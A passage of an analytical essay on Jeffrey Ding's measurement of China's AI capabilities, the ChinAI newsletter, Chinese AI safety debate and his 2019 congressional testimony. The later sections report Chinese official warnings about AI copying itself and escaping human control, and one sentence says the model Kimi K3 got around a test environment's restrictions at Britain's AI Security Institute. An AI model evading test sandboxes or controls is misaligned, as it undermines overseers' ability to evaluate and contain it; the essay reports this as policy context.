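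The last two rows use figures that Ding reported but did not put into the index. In June 2017 China had 159 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and the United States had 168. Ding left out supercomputers because any link to AI progress was still speculative. Between 2012 and July 2017 American companies made 66 of 79 acquisitions of AI companies, and Chinese companies made three, all by Baidu. Leaving out supercomputers lowered China's score and leaving out acquisitions raised it, so there is no sign that Ding chose the proxies to reach a particular answer.

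The index also combines data from different years, so its scores don't describe either country at a single point in time. The semiconductor and conference figures are from 2015, while three of the other proxies are from 2017. Older figures understate a country that is catching up, and China's AI sector was growing very fast. Of all the money investors had ever committed to it, over 90% came from 2014 to 2016.

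"About half" is a fair summary of these figures, since it is near the middle of the range. But a careful reader in 2018 should have been much more confident that the United States led in these inputs than that China had half of America's total.

### Ding's caveats

Ding called the index a "first-cut estimate" and wrote that the specific numbers mattered less than their relative sizes. The index could include only proxies with reliable data for both countries, and Ding thought some factors, such as the quality of data or the presence of a few research geniuses, were impossible to quantify.

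Ding weighted the drivers equally but had no firm basis for doing so, and therefore offered the weights as a first version that readers could adjust. In a 2016 survey, AI experts disagreed widely about how much progress depended on each driver, and other analysts thought the drivers' relative importance would keep changing.

Ding also pointed out that the drivers affect one another. Better GPUs had improved algorithms' performance, and new algorithms let researchers use more hardware by spreading a program over many processors. Competition between countries was also not entirely zero-sum, because researchers in different countries wrote papers together and American investors put money into Chinese start-ups.

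Ding suggested calculating the index for earlier years to look for a trend. That would have avoided some of the difficulty, because a poor proxy can still show change if its flaws stay the same from year to year. The 2018 report contains only one set of scores, and Ding's testimony to Congress the following year took a different approach.

### Objections to composite indexes

Economists and statisticians have long argued about scores that combine many measures, such as the United Nations' Human Development Index. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) review that literature in *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* as background to Stanford University's index of national AI activity. They report that critics focus on how an index weights its parts and adds them up.

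Weighting every measure equally is still a choice, and Fattorini and colleagues warn that it may oversimplify and introduce bias. Researchers can instead ask experts for weights or derive them statistically from how the measures vary together. Statistical weights are harder to interpret, and measures that vary together are not necessarily the ones that matter most for AI.

Simple averaging lets a strength in one driver offset a weakness in another at a constant rate. A country with every mobile phone in the world but no chips, researchers or companies would score 25 on Ding's index, well above China, although it could not train a model. One remedy is a geometric mean, which multiplies the four drivers and takes the fourth root, so a zero in any driver makes the whole score zero. With that formula, China scores 15.0 and the United States 25.0, a ratio of 0.60. A stricter rule would score each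 country only on its weakest driver, which would put China ahead by 5.8 to 5.5 because America's share of mobile users is slightly smaller than China's share of hardware.

Hardly anyone would accept that last result, and the main reason to reject it is that phones are a poor measure of America's data. But some version of the objection is right, because data is useless without chips to process it, and the value of both depends on researchers who know how to use them. Ding's average treats the drivers as perfect substitutes, which they are not, and nobody in 2018 knew how far one could replace another.

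A more basic objection is that Ding estimated capability from inputs, and called the same number a measure of AI "potential", "capabilities" and "power". None of the eight proxies measures how well a country's AI systems work. Elsewhere in the report, Ding wrote that Chinese researchers could quickly replicate the most advanced algorithms developed anywhere, which would narrow the performance gap without raising China's score. The index could also understate American strength. Yann LeCun, who directed Facebook's AI research, thought the most important American advantage was a handful of top laboratories, which would barely affect a count of experts.

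The problem is clearest in hardware. The semiconductor figure measures chip sales, although a laboratory can develop AI with chips it buys. Ding noted that China was a major market for American AI hardware, so a Chinese laboratory in 2018 could train its models on chips from the same American suppliers as its rivals. The eight-to-one gap was therefore a poor measure of how much computing power Chinese researchers had. It better indicated how much they could lose if the United States stopped selling to them, as it later did with its most advanced chips.

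### Other national indexes

The Center for Data Innovation compared China, the European Union and the United States on 30 metrics in 2019. Its parent organisation, ITIF (2019), announced a score of 44.2 for the United States, 32.3 for China and 23.5 for the EU. Castro and McLaughlin updated half of the metrics in January 2021, added one, and got almost the same scores (44.6, 32.0 and 23.3).

They gave each metric between 1 and 5 points, depending on how important they judged it to be, and usually divided the points among the regions in proportion to each region's total. In 2020, for example, China had 214 of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, the United States 113 and the EU 91. The metric was worth 2 points, so China received 1.02, the United States 0.54 and the EU 0.44. Where they lacked good numbers, they awarded points by the regions' rank.

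China's score on this index is 0.72 times America's, compared with 0.53 on Ding's, partly because this index leaves out other countries. If Ding had divided each total between China and the United States alone, China would have scored 39 and the United States 61, a ratio of 0.64. Mobile users account for most of that change. China's share of the world's mobile users is only 14.5 percentage points larger than America's, but when only the two countries are counted, China has 78% and the United States 22%.

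Castro and McLaughlin's choice of metrics explains the rest. They gave 25 of the 100 points to data and 10 to adoption, and China led in both. They measured adoption by the number of people working at firms that used or were testing AI, which reflects the size of the workforce as much as the use of AI. Firms using AI employed 252 million people in China and 36 million in the United States. Without data and adoption, China's ratio falls to 0.36, close to the 0.39 that Ding's index gives without data. When Castro and McLaughlin adjusted every metric for the number of workers, China scored 17.8 and the United States 58.0, a ratio of 0.31.

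They admitted that there is "no straightforward measure" of how much data a country has for AI, and some of the proxies they used are debatable. China received 2.5 of its 11.6 points for data for having the lowest regulatory barriers, and the EU came last, although Samm Sacks had thought China's 2018 privacy standard more onerous than the EU's. China's advantage also depended on the kind of data, since the United States led in "productivity data" with 966 million terabytes to China's 684 million.

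Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool covers 36 countries and, in its 2024 edition, used 42 indicators. Fattorini and colleagues rescaled each indicator so that the lowest country scored 0 and the highest 100:

score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Four senior members of the team then each proposed weights, and they used the median. Research and development received 29% of the weight, the economy 23%, infrastructure 17%, and policy and governance 11%, with the rest going to education, public opinion, responsible AI and diversity. Visitors to the website can set their own weights.

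For 2023 the United States scored 70.06 and China scored 40.17, or 57% of the American score. American companies attracted $67.22 billion of private AI investment, compared with $7.76 billion in China, and the United States produced 61 notable AI models to China's 15. China received nearly three times as many AI patents as the United States. Some other indicators have little connection with capability, such as those that give a country points for passing AI laws or for favourable comments about AI on social media. The education score counts only degree programmes taught in English, and Fattorini and colleagues gave it a low weight partly for that reason.

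*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) extended the data through 2024 and reduced the number of indicators. The new scores were 78.60 for the United States and 36.95 for China, according to Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub*. The ratio of China's score to the US score had fallen to 0.47, though some of the fall may come from the change in indicators. Stanford HAI promised another update by the end of 2026 in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

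| Index | Period of data | China | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Potential Index | Mostly 2015–2017 | 17 | 33 | 0.53 |
| Center for Data Innovation, first edition | Up to 2019 | 32.3 | 44.2 | 0.73 |
| Center for Data Innovation, second edition | Mostly 2017–2020 | 32.0 | 44.6 | 0.72 |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool, 2024 edition | 2023 | 40.17 | 70.06 | 0.57 |
| Global AI Vibrancy Tool, 2025 edition | 2024 | 36.95 | 78.60 | 0.47 |

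Tortoise Media, a British news company, built a larger index, with 122 indicators for 83 countries, grouped under implementation, innovation and investment. Fattorini and colleagues object that some of its measures, such as total public spending on research, are not specific to AI. The index still had its own section in *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025), a September 2025 survey of nine of the best-known indexes.

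Stanford's 0.57 and 0.47 are not on the same scale as Ding's 0.53, so they can't be read as support for it. Ding's scores are meant as shares of a world total, so a country scoring 17 has about half the share of one scoring 33. Stanford's scores measure distance from the lowest country. If internet speeds range from 50 to 300 megabits per second, for example, countries with speeds of 100 and 200 score 20 and 60, so a country with half the speed gets a third of the score. A total score combines a few dozen such conversions, so the ratio between two totals has no simple meaning.

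Indexes can also agree because they share sources. Ding and the Center for Data Innovation both used funding data from the research firm CB Insights, and the Center and Stanford both used the same list of supercomputers. If CB Insights missed many Chinese deals, every index that relied on it would underestimate Chinese funding, and their agreement would not be evidence that they were accurate.

The figures also come from different periods. Ding's are mostly from 2015 to 2017, and Stanford's 0.57 is for 2023, so both could be right only if China's relative position had hardly changed in between. Stanford's scores for earlier years suggest that it did change. Fattorini and colleagues found that China was ahead in 2017 and that the United States overtook it in 2018. Stanford warns that some indicators lack data for some years, so its 2017 result may be unreliable. But 2017 is the only year for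 which the two indexes can be compared, and they disagree about which country was ahead.

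## The ChinAI newsletter and what translation revealed

The AIPI's proxies could not show how well Chinese companies used their data, what Chinese engineers complained about, or whether anyone in China worried about dangerous AI. Ding looked for answers in what Chinese people were writing. In 2018 he began ChinAI, a newsletter of translated Chinese articles, reports and essays on AI, and he was still publishing it in 2026.

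### How Ding makes the newsletter

The newsletter grew out of the research for *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. In the McKinsey Global Institute interview *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding recalled working through a 500-page book on AI strategy by Tencent and CAICT, which few Western analysts had read. He emailed translated chapters to colleagues, who liked them, and he began sending the emails weekly. Ding had moved from Shanghai to Iowa at three and kept up his Chinese at weekend classes.

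In a typical issue, Ding links to a full English translation of one text, summarises it with his own comments, and recommends a few other things to read. About every two months he previews ten articles instead. Everyone gets the same content free, and readers who can afford it pay a subscription, part of which goes to contributors. Ding turned to contributors after severe neck pain in 2018 convinced him that he could not keep translating 10,000 words a week, as he explained in ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019). Ding's (2026) archive had reached issue 361 by early June 2026, an average of about five issues every six weeks.

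In the description of ChinAI's podcast edition, Ding (2026) states the newsletter's premise that, on many questions about China's AI, Chinese people writing in Chinese know the most. He grants that foreign reporters and China specialists can also help.

ChinAI's audience is small. The newsletter had more than 100 paying subscribers in late 2019. In 2022 it passed 10,000 subscribers, of whom just over 180 paid. ChinaTalk, a rival newsletter and podcast on China and technology, had 65,000 subscribers after growing 60% in a year, according to its *Our Year in Review* (2025). Ding chooses what he calls "unsexy" topics and does not expect them to attract many readers. Of the twelve issues from March to early June 2026, the one with the most reactions was about an American company, Anthropic, and its view of competition with China. It drew 68 reactions, and no other issue drew more than 25. An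 issue on Chinese safety evaluations drew 15.

### News travelled mostly one way

In a review of the newsletter's first year, Ding reported that big developments in Western AI appeared in Chinese within a day or two. His examples included a report on malicious uses of AI, breakthroughs at DeepMind and OpenAI, and an op-ed by the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Chinese technology outlets competed hard for readers, so they translated this material quickly and added their own analysis. Many of the articles Ding translated that year came from three of these outlets, Xinzhiyuan, Leiphone and Jiqizhixin.

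Much less Chinese writing reached English readers. TechNode, an English-language outlet that covers Chinese technology, noted that Andrew Ng, formerly Baidu's chief scientist, had made the same point years earlier. A fairly obvious cause is that far more Chinese engineers read English than Western engineers read Chinese. The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction, because Ding's "day or two" is an impression from a lot of reading, and he gave no matching figure for how long Chinese articles took to appear in English or how many ever did.

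Because so little Chinese writing was translated into English, Americans could misjudge China's AI for years without anyone correcting them. Ding thought they consistently overestimated it, partly because interest groups and the press exaggerated and partly because hardly anyone examined the technical details of what Chinese companies were doing.

The language barrier is probably lower in 2026. AI models now translate Chinese well and cheaply, and ChinaTalk alone published more than 150 editions in 2025 on Chinese AI labs, policy and applications. A newsletter like Ding's is now useful mainly because someone has picked out what is worth reading.

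### What the company figures left out

Some of the early translations are relevant to the weakest part of the index, which measured a country's data by its number of mobile users. Li Guofei, a well-known writer in China's investment community, interviewed insiders at Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat. Li found that Tencent's algorithms "still give a very imprecise profile of users", because each department treated its customer data as private property. The department that ran WeChat's advertising algorithms could not use the WeChat team's data. Li also called the number of engineers working only on algorithms "pitifully few".

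The company had an enormous number of users but could not pool the data it already had. The AIPI would still have counted all of those users. Li's essay covers one company at one time, and American companies have feuding departments too, but it is a good reason to distrust any argument that a large population leads directly to more data and better AI.

In "Only Baidu and Huawei are Really Doing AI", a writer for Huxiu, a Chinese business and technology commentary site, made the wider complaint that China's four technology giants had built a top-heavy industry, with many applications but few companies making the chips and software frameworks beneath them. The index used a count of AI companies, which does not distinguish companies that make applications from those that make chips and frameworks.

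Ding also came to doubt that AI divides neatly between countries. Microsoft's research lab in Beijing had trained more than 4,800 Chinese interns, over 500 of whom were then working at large Chinese technology companies. The lab's researchers were also important to Microsoft. The index would have credited the lab's conference papers to one country or the other, but both countries benefited from them.

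Other findings from that year were more troubling. Megvii, one of China's most successful facial-recognition companies, became an official technical supporter of a police video laboratory in Xinjiang. Security was the largest category in a consultancy's list of the top 100 Chinese AI companies. Ding again urged readers to be precise, because camera costs, computing power and the limits of facial recognition still prevented the police from tracking people continuously in real time.

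### Zhao Tingyang on superintelligence

Ding devoted all of issue 14, from around June 2018, to a long essay by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. The issue's title, *The Bostrom of China?*, compares Zhao with the founder of FHI. Zhao listed four near-term worries: a paradox about self-driving cars that he distinguished from the trolley problem, unemployment, people's growing alienation from one another, and AI weapons. He regarded superintelligence as a threat to human existence and set out minimum conditions for safety.

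One was practically unlimited energy, for example from very efficient solar power, so that humans and machines would not have to compete for it. Another was a kind of bomb inside the AI system that would destroy it if it tried to modify its own programming. Zhao also wanted a new kind of world politics based on *tianxia*, or "all under heaven", an old Chinese idea of the world as a single political community.

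The proposals have gaps. Abundant energy removes one motive for conflict, but a machine might have others, such as getting land or materials, or avoiding being switched off. The bomb works only if the machine can't disable it first, and it would also rule out harmless self-improvement. A world government that could enforce such rules would probably have to exist before the technology did.

Ding presented the essay as proof, "once and for all", that Chinese people did discuss AI ethics. One essay can refute the claim that there was no such discussion, but it can't show how common the discussion was. The way Ding found the essay is a reason for caution here, since he had never heard of Zhao until a friend sent it to him. A professor of political philosophy then assured him that Zhao was very influential in China.

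### A conference report from Beijing

Issue 73, from late 2019, covers the first global conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which about 1,500 people attended. Beijing's science commission and a district government had set up the academy a year earlier to carry out the city's AI plan. An anonymous contributor took notes and translated speeches and slides, and Ding commented on them.

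The contributor saw local governments working very hard to put the State Council plan into practice. The academy meant to choose 300 AI scholars over three years and give each about $71,000 a year, or some $21 million a year once all were in place. Its dean complained that even the youngest scholar was not young enough, because Turing and Gödel had made their great contributions at 24. The Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, also at the conference, had built a code-sharing site in case the United States cut off access to GitHub, the American site that most programmers use. The contributor doubted that it would catch on. Programmers want to use the site their collaborators already use, which makes it hard for a new one to attract them.

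Ding was harsher about the academy. Its dean credited it with the world's largest dataset for object detection, but Ding found that the paper introducing the dataset came from Megvii and listed the academy as one of three sources of support. His interpretation, which he called cynical, was that the academy's technical contribution was largely public relations aimed at bureaucrats. He made an exception for its work on ethics and safety.

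The Peng Cheng Laboratory interested Ding more because it gave universities and smaller companies access to computing power. Its cluster could perform 100 petaflops (100 million billion calculations a second), and the laboratory planned to increase that tenfold the next year. But Ding pointed out that the total combined machines in different cities. Chips training one large model must exchange results constantly, so scattered machines with slow links are much less useful for this than the same number in one building.

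The slides also allow a check on the AIPI. Ding had compared FPGA makers by financing, and American companies received less than half of it. Gao Wen, the laboratory's director, said two American companies, Xilinx and Altera, held nearly 90% of the market. If the index used 90% for the United States and gave China the remaining 10%, China would score 17.4 and the United States 38.5, and the ratio between them would fall from 0.53 to 0.45. Gao also listed weaknesses that the index left out, such as high-end sensors.

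### Returning to "China's Palantir"

In May 2018 Ding wrote about MiningLamp, a start-up that sold data analysis to Chinese police departments and that people called "China's Palantir". Palantir is an American company that began with military, intelligence and police customers and now earns 46% of its revenue from businesses. Ding returned to the subject in ChinAI's *A 10,000-character treatise on China's Palantir?* (2026), with a translation of a long article from Leiphone. Chinese companies were still trying to catch up with Palantir and remained far behind.

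Palantir sends engineers to work alongside customers, learn what they need, and turn the lessons into a standard product. Zhang Chi, who has worked in the industry for more than twenty years, told Leiphone that Chinese companies would not pay for that much consulting. MiningLamp's vice president, Menglin Li, said that the firm's staff must first work out how a client's old computer systems were built, whereas Western clients' systems tend to be more uniform.

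Li also said that Palantir employees serve as officers in the US military, which he called "almost unimaginable in China". Ding highlighted this because many people assume that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" gives the army easy access to private technology companies. In 2018 he had named the degree of civil-military integration as something to watch, and Li's remark is evidence that it was still limited in this part of the industry. The same may not be true of police work, MiningLamp's original market.

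Li has an obvious interest in blaming customers for MiningLamp's troubles, but there is some support from outside the company. *NDA studies Palantir for China's data playbook* (2026), by the research firm Trivium China, reports that on 15 May 2026 China's National Data Administration held a lecture on learning from Palantir, and that its director and all four deputies attended. Trivium also thought Palantir's real advantage was sorting out messy data before any AI uses it.

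The follow-up is also useful because newsletters rarely revisit companies they once described as rising. Anyone who read only the 2018 issue might have thought China would soon have its own Palantir.

### Translation as evidence

Chinese authors writing for Chinese readers have little reason to impress or frighten foreigners, so the self-criticism in these texts is more credible than a press release in English, though it is not disinterested. Gao ran a government laboratory meant to reduce dependence on American technology, and a long list of Chinese hardware weaknesses is also an argument for his budget. Ding handled the academy's claim about the dataset well by finding a document that the academy's dean had not written.

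Ding's choice of texts is a bigger difficulty. He believed that Westerners overestimated China, and essays by disappointed Chinese insiders support that belief. A translator with the opposite view could have filled a weekly newsletter with triumphant ones. Ding does not seem to have selected only for weakness, since in April 2026 he featured a Chinese article whose title warned against overestimating Nvidia and underestimating DeepSeek. But he never drew a sample, so readers can't tell from ChinAI what proportion of Chinese writers hold any given view. In 2022 he raised a related worry, writing that newsletters dominated by a "singular (often male) voice" can do harm if they grow too big.

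Ding draws heavily on the technology press. Both the Palantir article and the feature in ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review* came from Leiphone. Such outlets know the industry well, but they rely on executives for quotations and on dramatic stories to attract readers. In the May 2026 round-up, eight of the nine Chinese articles that Ding linked to were WeChat posts. One of these was a *People's Daily* commentary, so WeChat carries official writing too. However, the Chinese authorities censor the platform, and posts can disappear.

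Censorship probably distorts some subjects much more than others. Chinese writers can call Tencent disorganised or mock a state-backed laboratory, but they can't freely criticise Xi Jinping's technology policy or describe a secret military programme. Companies everywhere also keep their unreleased models secret. So a lack of coverage of these subjects in the newsletter isn't evidence that nothing is happening.

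Official texts sometimes become public. In 2018 the computer-vision researcher Tan Tieniu lectured the standing committee of China's legislature on AI and its social effects. ChinAI carried a partial translation, and DigiChina then published a completed and edited version, *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018). A second team of editors reduces the risk of mistranslation that comes with one person working to a weekly deadline.

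### Early Chinese writing on AI safety

The last of the four myths that Ding tried to correct in the 2018 report was that people in China hardly discussed AI ethics and safety. He answered that substantive discussion was emerging, and his main evidence was the Tencent book. One chapter goes through the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of guidelines that AI researchers and others drew up in California in 2017. The book calls for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. The second phrase is probably an allusion to the Monkey King, a hero of Chinese fiction whose headband tightens painfully when his master recites a spell. Many Chinese researchers were also helping to translate a report on ethical design by the IEEE, the international engineers' association.

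Ding acknowledged that his evidence was mixed. Some Chinese AI leaders dismissed calls for regulation and had no patience for philosophising. Few researchers at Chinese institutions had signed Western open letters about AI. This is the closest thing to a count of concerned researchers, and it suggests that concern was rare, but the number of signatures also depended on who received the letters and how risky it was to sign a foreign petition.

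By the end of the newsletter's first year, Ding had found Zhao's essay and an article by Zhihua Zhou, who leads a respected AI laboratory at Nanjing University. Writing for the China Computer Federation, Zhou argued that researchers should stay away from strong AI, roughly AI with human-level intelligence, even if it is possible. His position was more restrictive than that of the leading Western laboratories, since DeepMind and OpenAI were both trying to build strong AI. Zhou was not trying to build it himself, so he gave up little by taking this position.

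Ding had enough evidence to show that the discussion existed and that some prominent people took part, but not that it influenced any company or ministry.

### The government's warnings

Officials have since taken up the subject. Most of the following comes from *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

| Date | Source | On losing control of AI |
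|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Safety framework under the internet regulator | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control |
| September 2025 | Expanded framework | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; "preventing loss of control" becomes a principle |
| May 2026 | Joint guidelines on AI agents | Developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour; users keep the final decision |
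| July 2026 | Speech by Xi Jinping in Shanghai | AI should "always remain under human control" |
| November 2026 | Essay in *Qiushi* | Leading models already show signs of escaping human constraint |

Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, describes another government framework, which warned that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

In 2024 officials wrote only that they could not rule out such behaviour in future systems. Two years later the Communist Party's theory journal described signs of it in existing systems. The guidelines on agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are the most practical item in the table because they contain instructions for developers, while the other items are statements of principle.

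The Chinese word *anquan* makes these texts harder to interpret because it means both "safety" and "security". Chinese officials have most often used it for public order and social stability. When a ministry promises AI *anquan*, it may mean that chatbots will avoid forbidden political topics. A translator has to pick one English word, and "safety" can make a censorship rule sound as if it concerns the kind of safety FHI studied. The frameworks of 2024 and 2025 avoid this ambiguity because they specify the danger.

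### The *Qiushi* essay

In *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, published on 16 November 2026, Qing Yuan (2026) warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and might threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean a burst of progress. On that reading, the passage is less about machines that improve themselves, but it still warns of a possible threat to human survival.

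The warning is one sentence in a long essay, at the end of a paragraph on cross-border risks. It follows faked recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and Qing Yuan introduces it as more alarming than any of these. Elsewhere in the essay, Qing Yuan attacks unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs, and complains that a few rich countries hold 87% of large AI models.

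The essay's remedies are modest by comparison. Qing Yuan wants governments to share tools for finding risks and tracing software flaws, set red lines, and build systems for early warning and emergency response, but does not call for slowing AI development. Because the great powers distrust one another, Qing Yuan says cooperation should begin with less sensitive issues such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. That may be realistic, but it is a strange place to start if the worst danger is AI that escapes control.

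This is hard to dismiss as a slip, though some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy. It extends a position that officials had been developing since 2024, and on 27 November *Qiushi*'s website ran a shorter article that repeated the sentence word for word but left out the remedies. A day after meeting Xi that month, President Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. China's account of the meeting gives little detail.

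### Researchers and companies

Official concern has spread unevenly to the people who build AI. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) presents differing impressions from two visitors to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Alvin Graylin found that leading Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as compliance with rules they already consider a burden. Their staff rarely mentioned loss of control as a priority. In his account, regulators still cared mainly about what chatbots say. Several people told him that American chip restrictions make Chinese AI less safe, because a company short of computing power will cut back on testing. That may be true, but companies that want more chips also have an incentive to say it.

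Paul Triolo, who had also attended the previous year's conference, saw a major change in thinking. He described a growing network of institutes that test advanced models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory runs OpenCompass, a system that covers hundreds of benchmarks, and has a research programme on safety and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In Beijing, the institute led by Zeng Yi has developed tests that cover risks up to and including catastrophic and existential ones. CAICT, which helped write the Tencent book in 2017, now runs its own AI safety evaluations.

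The two accounts are partly compatible, since Graylin was mostly describing companies and Triolo was mostly describing institutes. They conflict on the government. Graylin predicted that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to win support in China, while Triolo thought Xi's remarks on safety were groundbreaking. The *Qiushi* essay supports Triolo on official language. Graylin may still be right about daily enforcement, since speeches and essays are poor evidence of it.

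The institutes also lack power over the companies. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory could demand access to a company's model before release, or that its results affected regulators' decisions. The laboratory also builds models that compete with the ones it might test. An incident in August 2026 showed the need for such testing, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

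Ding's 2018 claim that a discussion was emerging has held up very well, and his remark that Chinese thinkers had no consensus on where AI development should end is still true. In February 2026 China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview in which Zeng discussed the risks of superintelligence with a commentator from the *People's Daily*. An open letter calling for a temporary prohibition on developing superintelligence had prompted the interview. Few Chinese researchers had signed letters of this kind in 2018, but one was now a subject for the Party's main newspaper. Scholars at Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, are more suspicious. They argue that American talk of "existential risks" presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it.

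Zhou's advice has had little effect on the industry. Chinese laboratories now openly pursue human-level AI, though Graylin reports that they define it modestly, as a system smart enough to do human work, and treat it as one aim among several. According to jacquesthibs, Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Zhipu, another leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", which is close to the behaviour Zhao wanted a bomb to prevent.

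## The 2019 testimony to Congress

On 7 June 2019, Ding testified before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to monitor the security effects of trade with China. Toner, by then director of strategy at CSET, and Kania, of CNAS, joined him on the AI panel. Both had commented on his 2018 report. The commission's *Hearing on Technology, Trade, and Military-Civil Fusion* (2019) contains their statements and the commissioners' questions.

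Ding again argued that Americans overestimated China, but this time he compared the two countries on one measure at a time instead of combining the measures into the AIPI.

### The AI abstraction problem

Ding told the commissioners that people used "AI" for anything from "fuzzy branches of mathematics to drone swarms". He called this the AI abstraction problem. When the term is that broad, people can mistake evidence about one thing for evidence about another, and nobody can measure a country's "AI capability" without saying which part they mean.

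His example came from *Rise of the Machines*, a white paper on AI policy that two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, published in September 2018 (Hurd and Kelly, 2018). They wrote that American leadership in AI was no longer guaranteed, and printed a chart that they said showed "China's rapidly growing investment in AI". The chart's figures were for research and development of every kind. China's total had risen 200% between 2000 and 2015, and the National Science Board expected it to pass the American total by the end of 2018. Roll Call then misreported this forecast as being about AI, in an article headlined *China Will Close Artificial Intelligence Gap by End of 2018, Lawmakers Warn* (2018).

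The mistake was large. Hurd and Kelly put total American research spending in 2015 at $497 billion. Ding put the US government's unclassified spending on AI research that year at $1.1 billion, or about 0.2% of the total. Companies spent much more on AI than the government did, but total research spending could still rise or fall by tens of billions of dollars without any change in AI research.

Ding's 2018 index had a milder form of the same problem, since it used sales of all semiconductors as a proxy for AI hardware, and so did one of his comparisons in the testimony. He argued that corporate research mattered more than government research, and that the United States was far ahead because it had twelve of the twenty software and computer-services companies with the largest research budgets, while China had three. He acknowledged in a footnote that these were the companies' entire research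 budgets. They are a closer measure of AI spending than a national total that includes jet engines, but they also cover research other than AI.

### Three ways to divide AI

Ding divided national capability in three ways: by inputs and outputs, by layers of the industry, and by fields of AI.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| AI patent applications later filed in another country as well | 4% | 32% |
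| Citations of AI papers in 2016, against the world average | 15% below | 83% above |
| Share of the world's AI practitioners | 13% | 26% |
| Share of the world's AI experts | 2% | 41% |
| Share of AI open-source software, by home of main developers | 13% | 66% |
| Facial-recognition patents, 2017 | 900 | Under 150 |
| Military patents mentioning "autonomous" or "unmanned", 2003–2015 | Under 100 | Over 700 |

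Inputs include money and researchers, and outputs include patents and papers. China led the world in the number of AI patents and papers, but Ding argued that their quality was lower. Inventors have to pay to file in each new country, so they usually file abroad only when they expect a patent to be worth something there. Ding also cited an estimate that government subsidies had inflated China's patent count by more than 20%.

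The patent measure is clearly flawed, since Japan scores 40% on it and few people in 2019 thought Japan was ahead of the United States in AI. A company with a huge home market has less reason to file abroad, which probably lowers the Chinese figure. The citation figures are harder to dismiss. They imply that the average American paper received about 2.15 times as many citations as the average Chinese one (1.83 / 0.85), though China could still have matched the American total by publishing 2.15 times as many papers.

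Ding distinguished practitioners, who can apply existing AI software to a problem, from experts, who can lead a project or do fundamental research. His practitioner figures are the Tencent headcount he had used in the AIPI, where he called these people "AI experts". His expert figures come from the company Element AI and show the United States ahead of China by twenty to one, compared with two to one for practitioners. Using the expert figures in the index would have changed the scores only modestly, giving China 15.7 and the United States 34.4 and lowering the ratio from 0.53 to 0.46.

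The second division was into layers. The top layer is applications, such as smart speakers. The middle layer is the technologies that applications use, such as speech recognition, and the bottom layer is a foundation of shared tools. Ding thought most people looked only at the upper layers, where Chinese start-ups were doing very well. In the foundation, he concentrated on open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. The figures of 66% and 13% came from a Chinese government white paper. Its contributors, who included Baidu and Huawei, called this "an area that must be fought for". They had some reason to exaggerate the weakness if they wanted support for their own projects, but the gap is so wide that it would still exist even if they had exaggerated a good deal.

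Toner testified that Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch were by far the most widely used platforms for building AI. Chinese engineers could download either for free, but that did not give them the advantage of owning the platform that everyone else used. Kania added that the Chinese government was starting to back platforms of its own for medical AI, self-driving vehicles and smart cities.

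Third, Ding compared the two countries by field. China was ahead in facial recognition, helped by an expansive surveillance system and data that police shared with companies. Chinese companies also had an advantage in processing the Chinese language, though Microsoft had made inroads. American companies led in many business applications and in autonomous vehicles, and the United States had about seven times as many military patents in the area.

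The evidence on fields is the weakest of the three. Ding relied on a raw count of Chinese patents to show China's lead in facial recognition, just after explaining why such counts mislead. The military count stops in 2015, and armies keep much of their best work secret. When a commissioner asked whether he and Kania disagreed, Ding accepted the point about secrecy and deferred to her on the Chinese military, but he noted that arms makers patent many components of secret systems.

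### What Ding concluded and recommended

Ding concluded that China was "not poised to overtake the U.S." in AI. He argued that the United States had lasting advantages in research quality, in the foundation layer and in what he called "key" fields. He gave no date, so the claim is hard to test as a forecast. It also depends on a judgement about which parts of AI capability matter most, although he had avoided weighting them explicitly by dropping the index. Someone who cared most about start-ups could have used his own 2017 funding figures to put China ahead.

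He made three recommendations:

- **Assess before acting.** Because the United States was ahead, it had time to avoid hasty industrial policy, which often backfires. Congress should improve its knowledge of both countries' capabilities, for example by reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, its own advisory office on science, which it had closed in 1995.
- **Build American strength.** Ding preferred this to concentrating on blocking Chinese investment. He wanted help for inventions in the "valley of death" between a promising result and a product in wide use, including a Defense Department loan programme for risky start-ups.
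- **Make AI safer.** The government should work to prevent accidents, unexpected behaviour and loss of control, and worry less about "supremacy over China".

The first recommendation depends on the United States being ahead. If Ding was wrong about that, waiting for better assessments could have been harmful. The third is good advice whichever country is ahead, and is the closest to the concerns of the institute where he worked.

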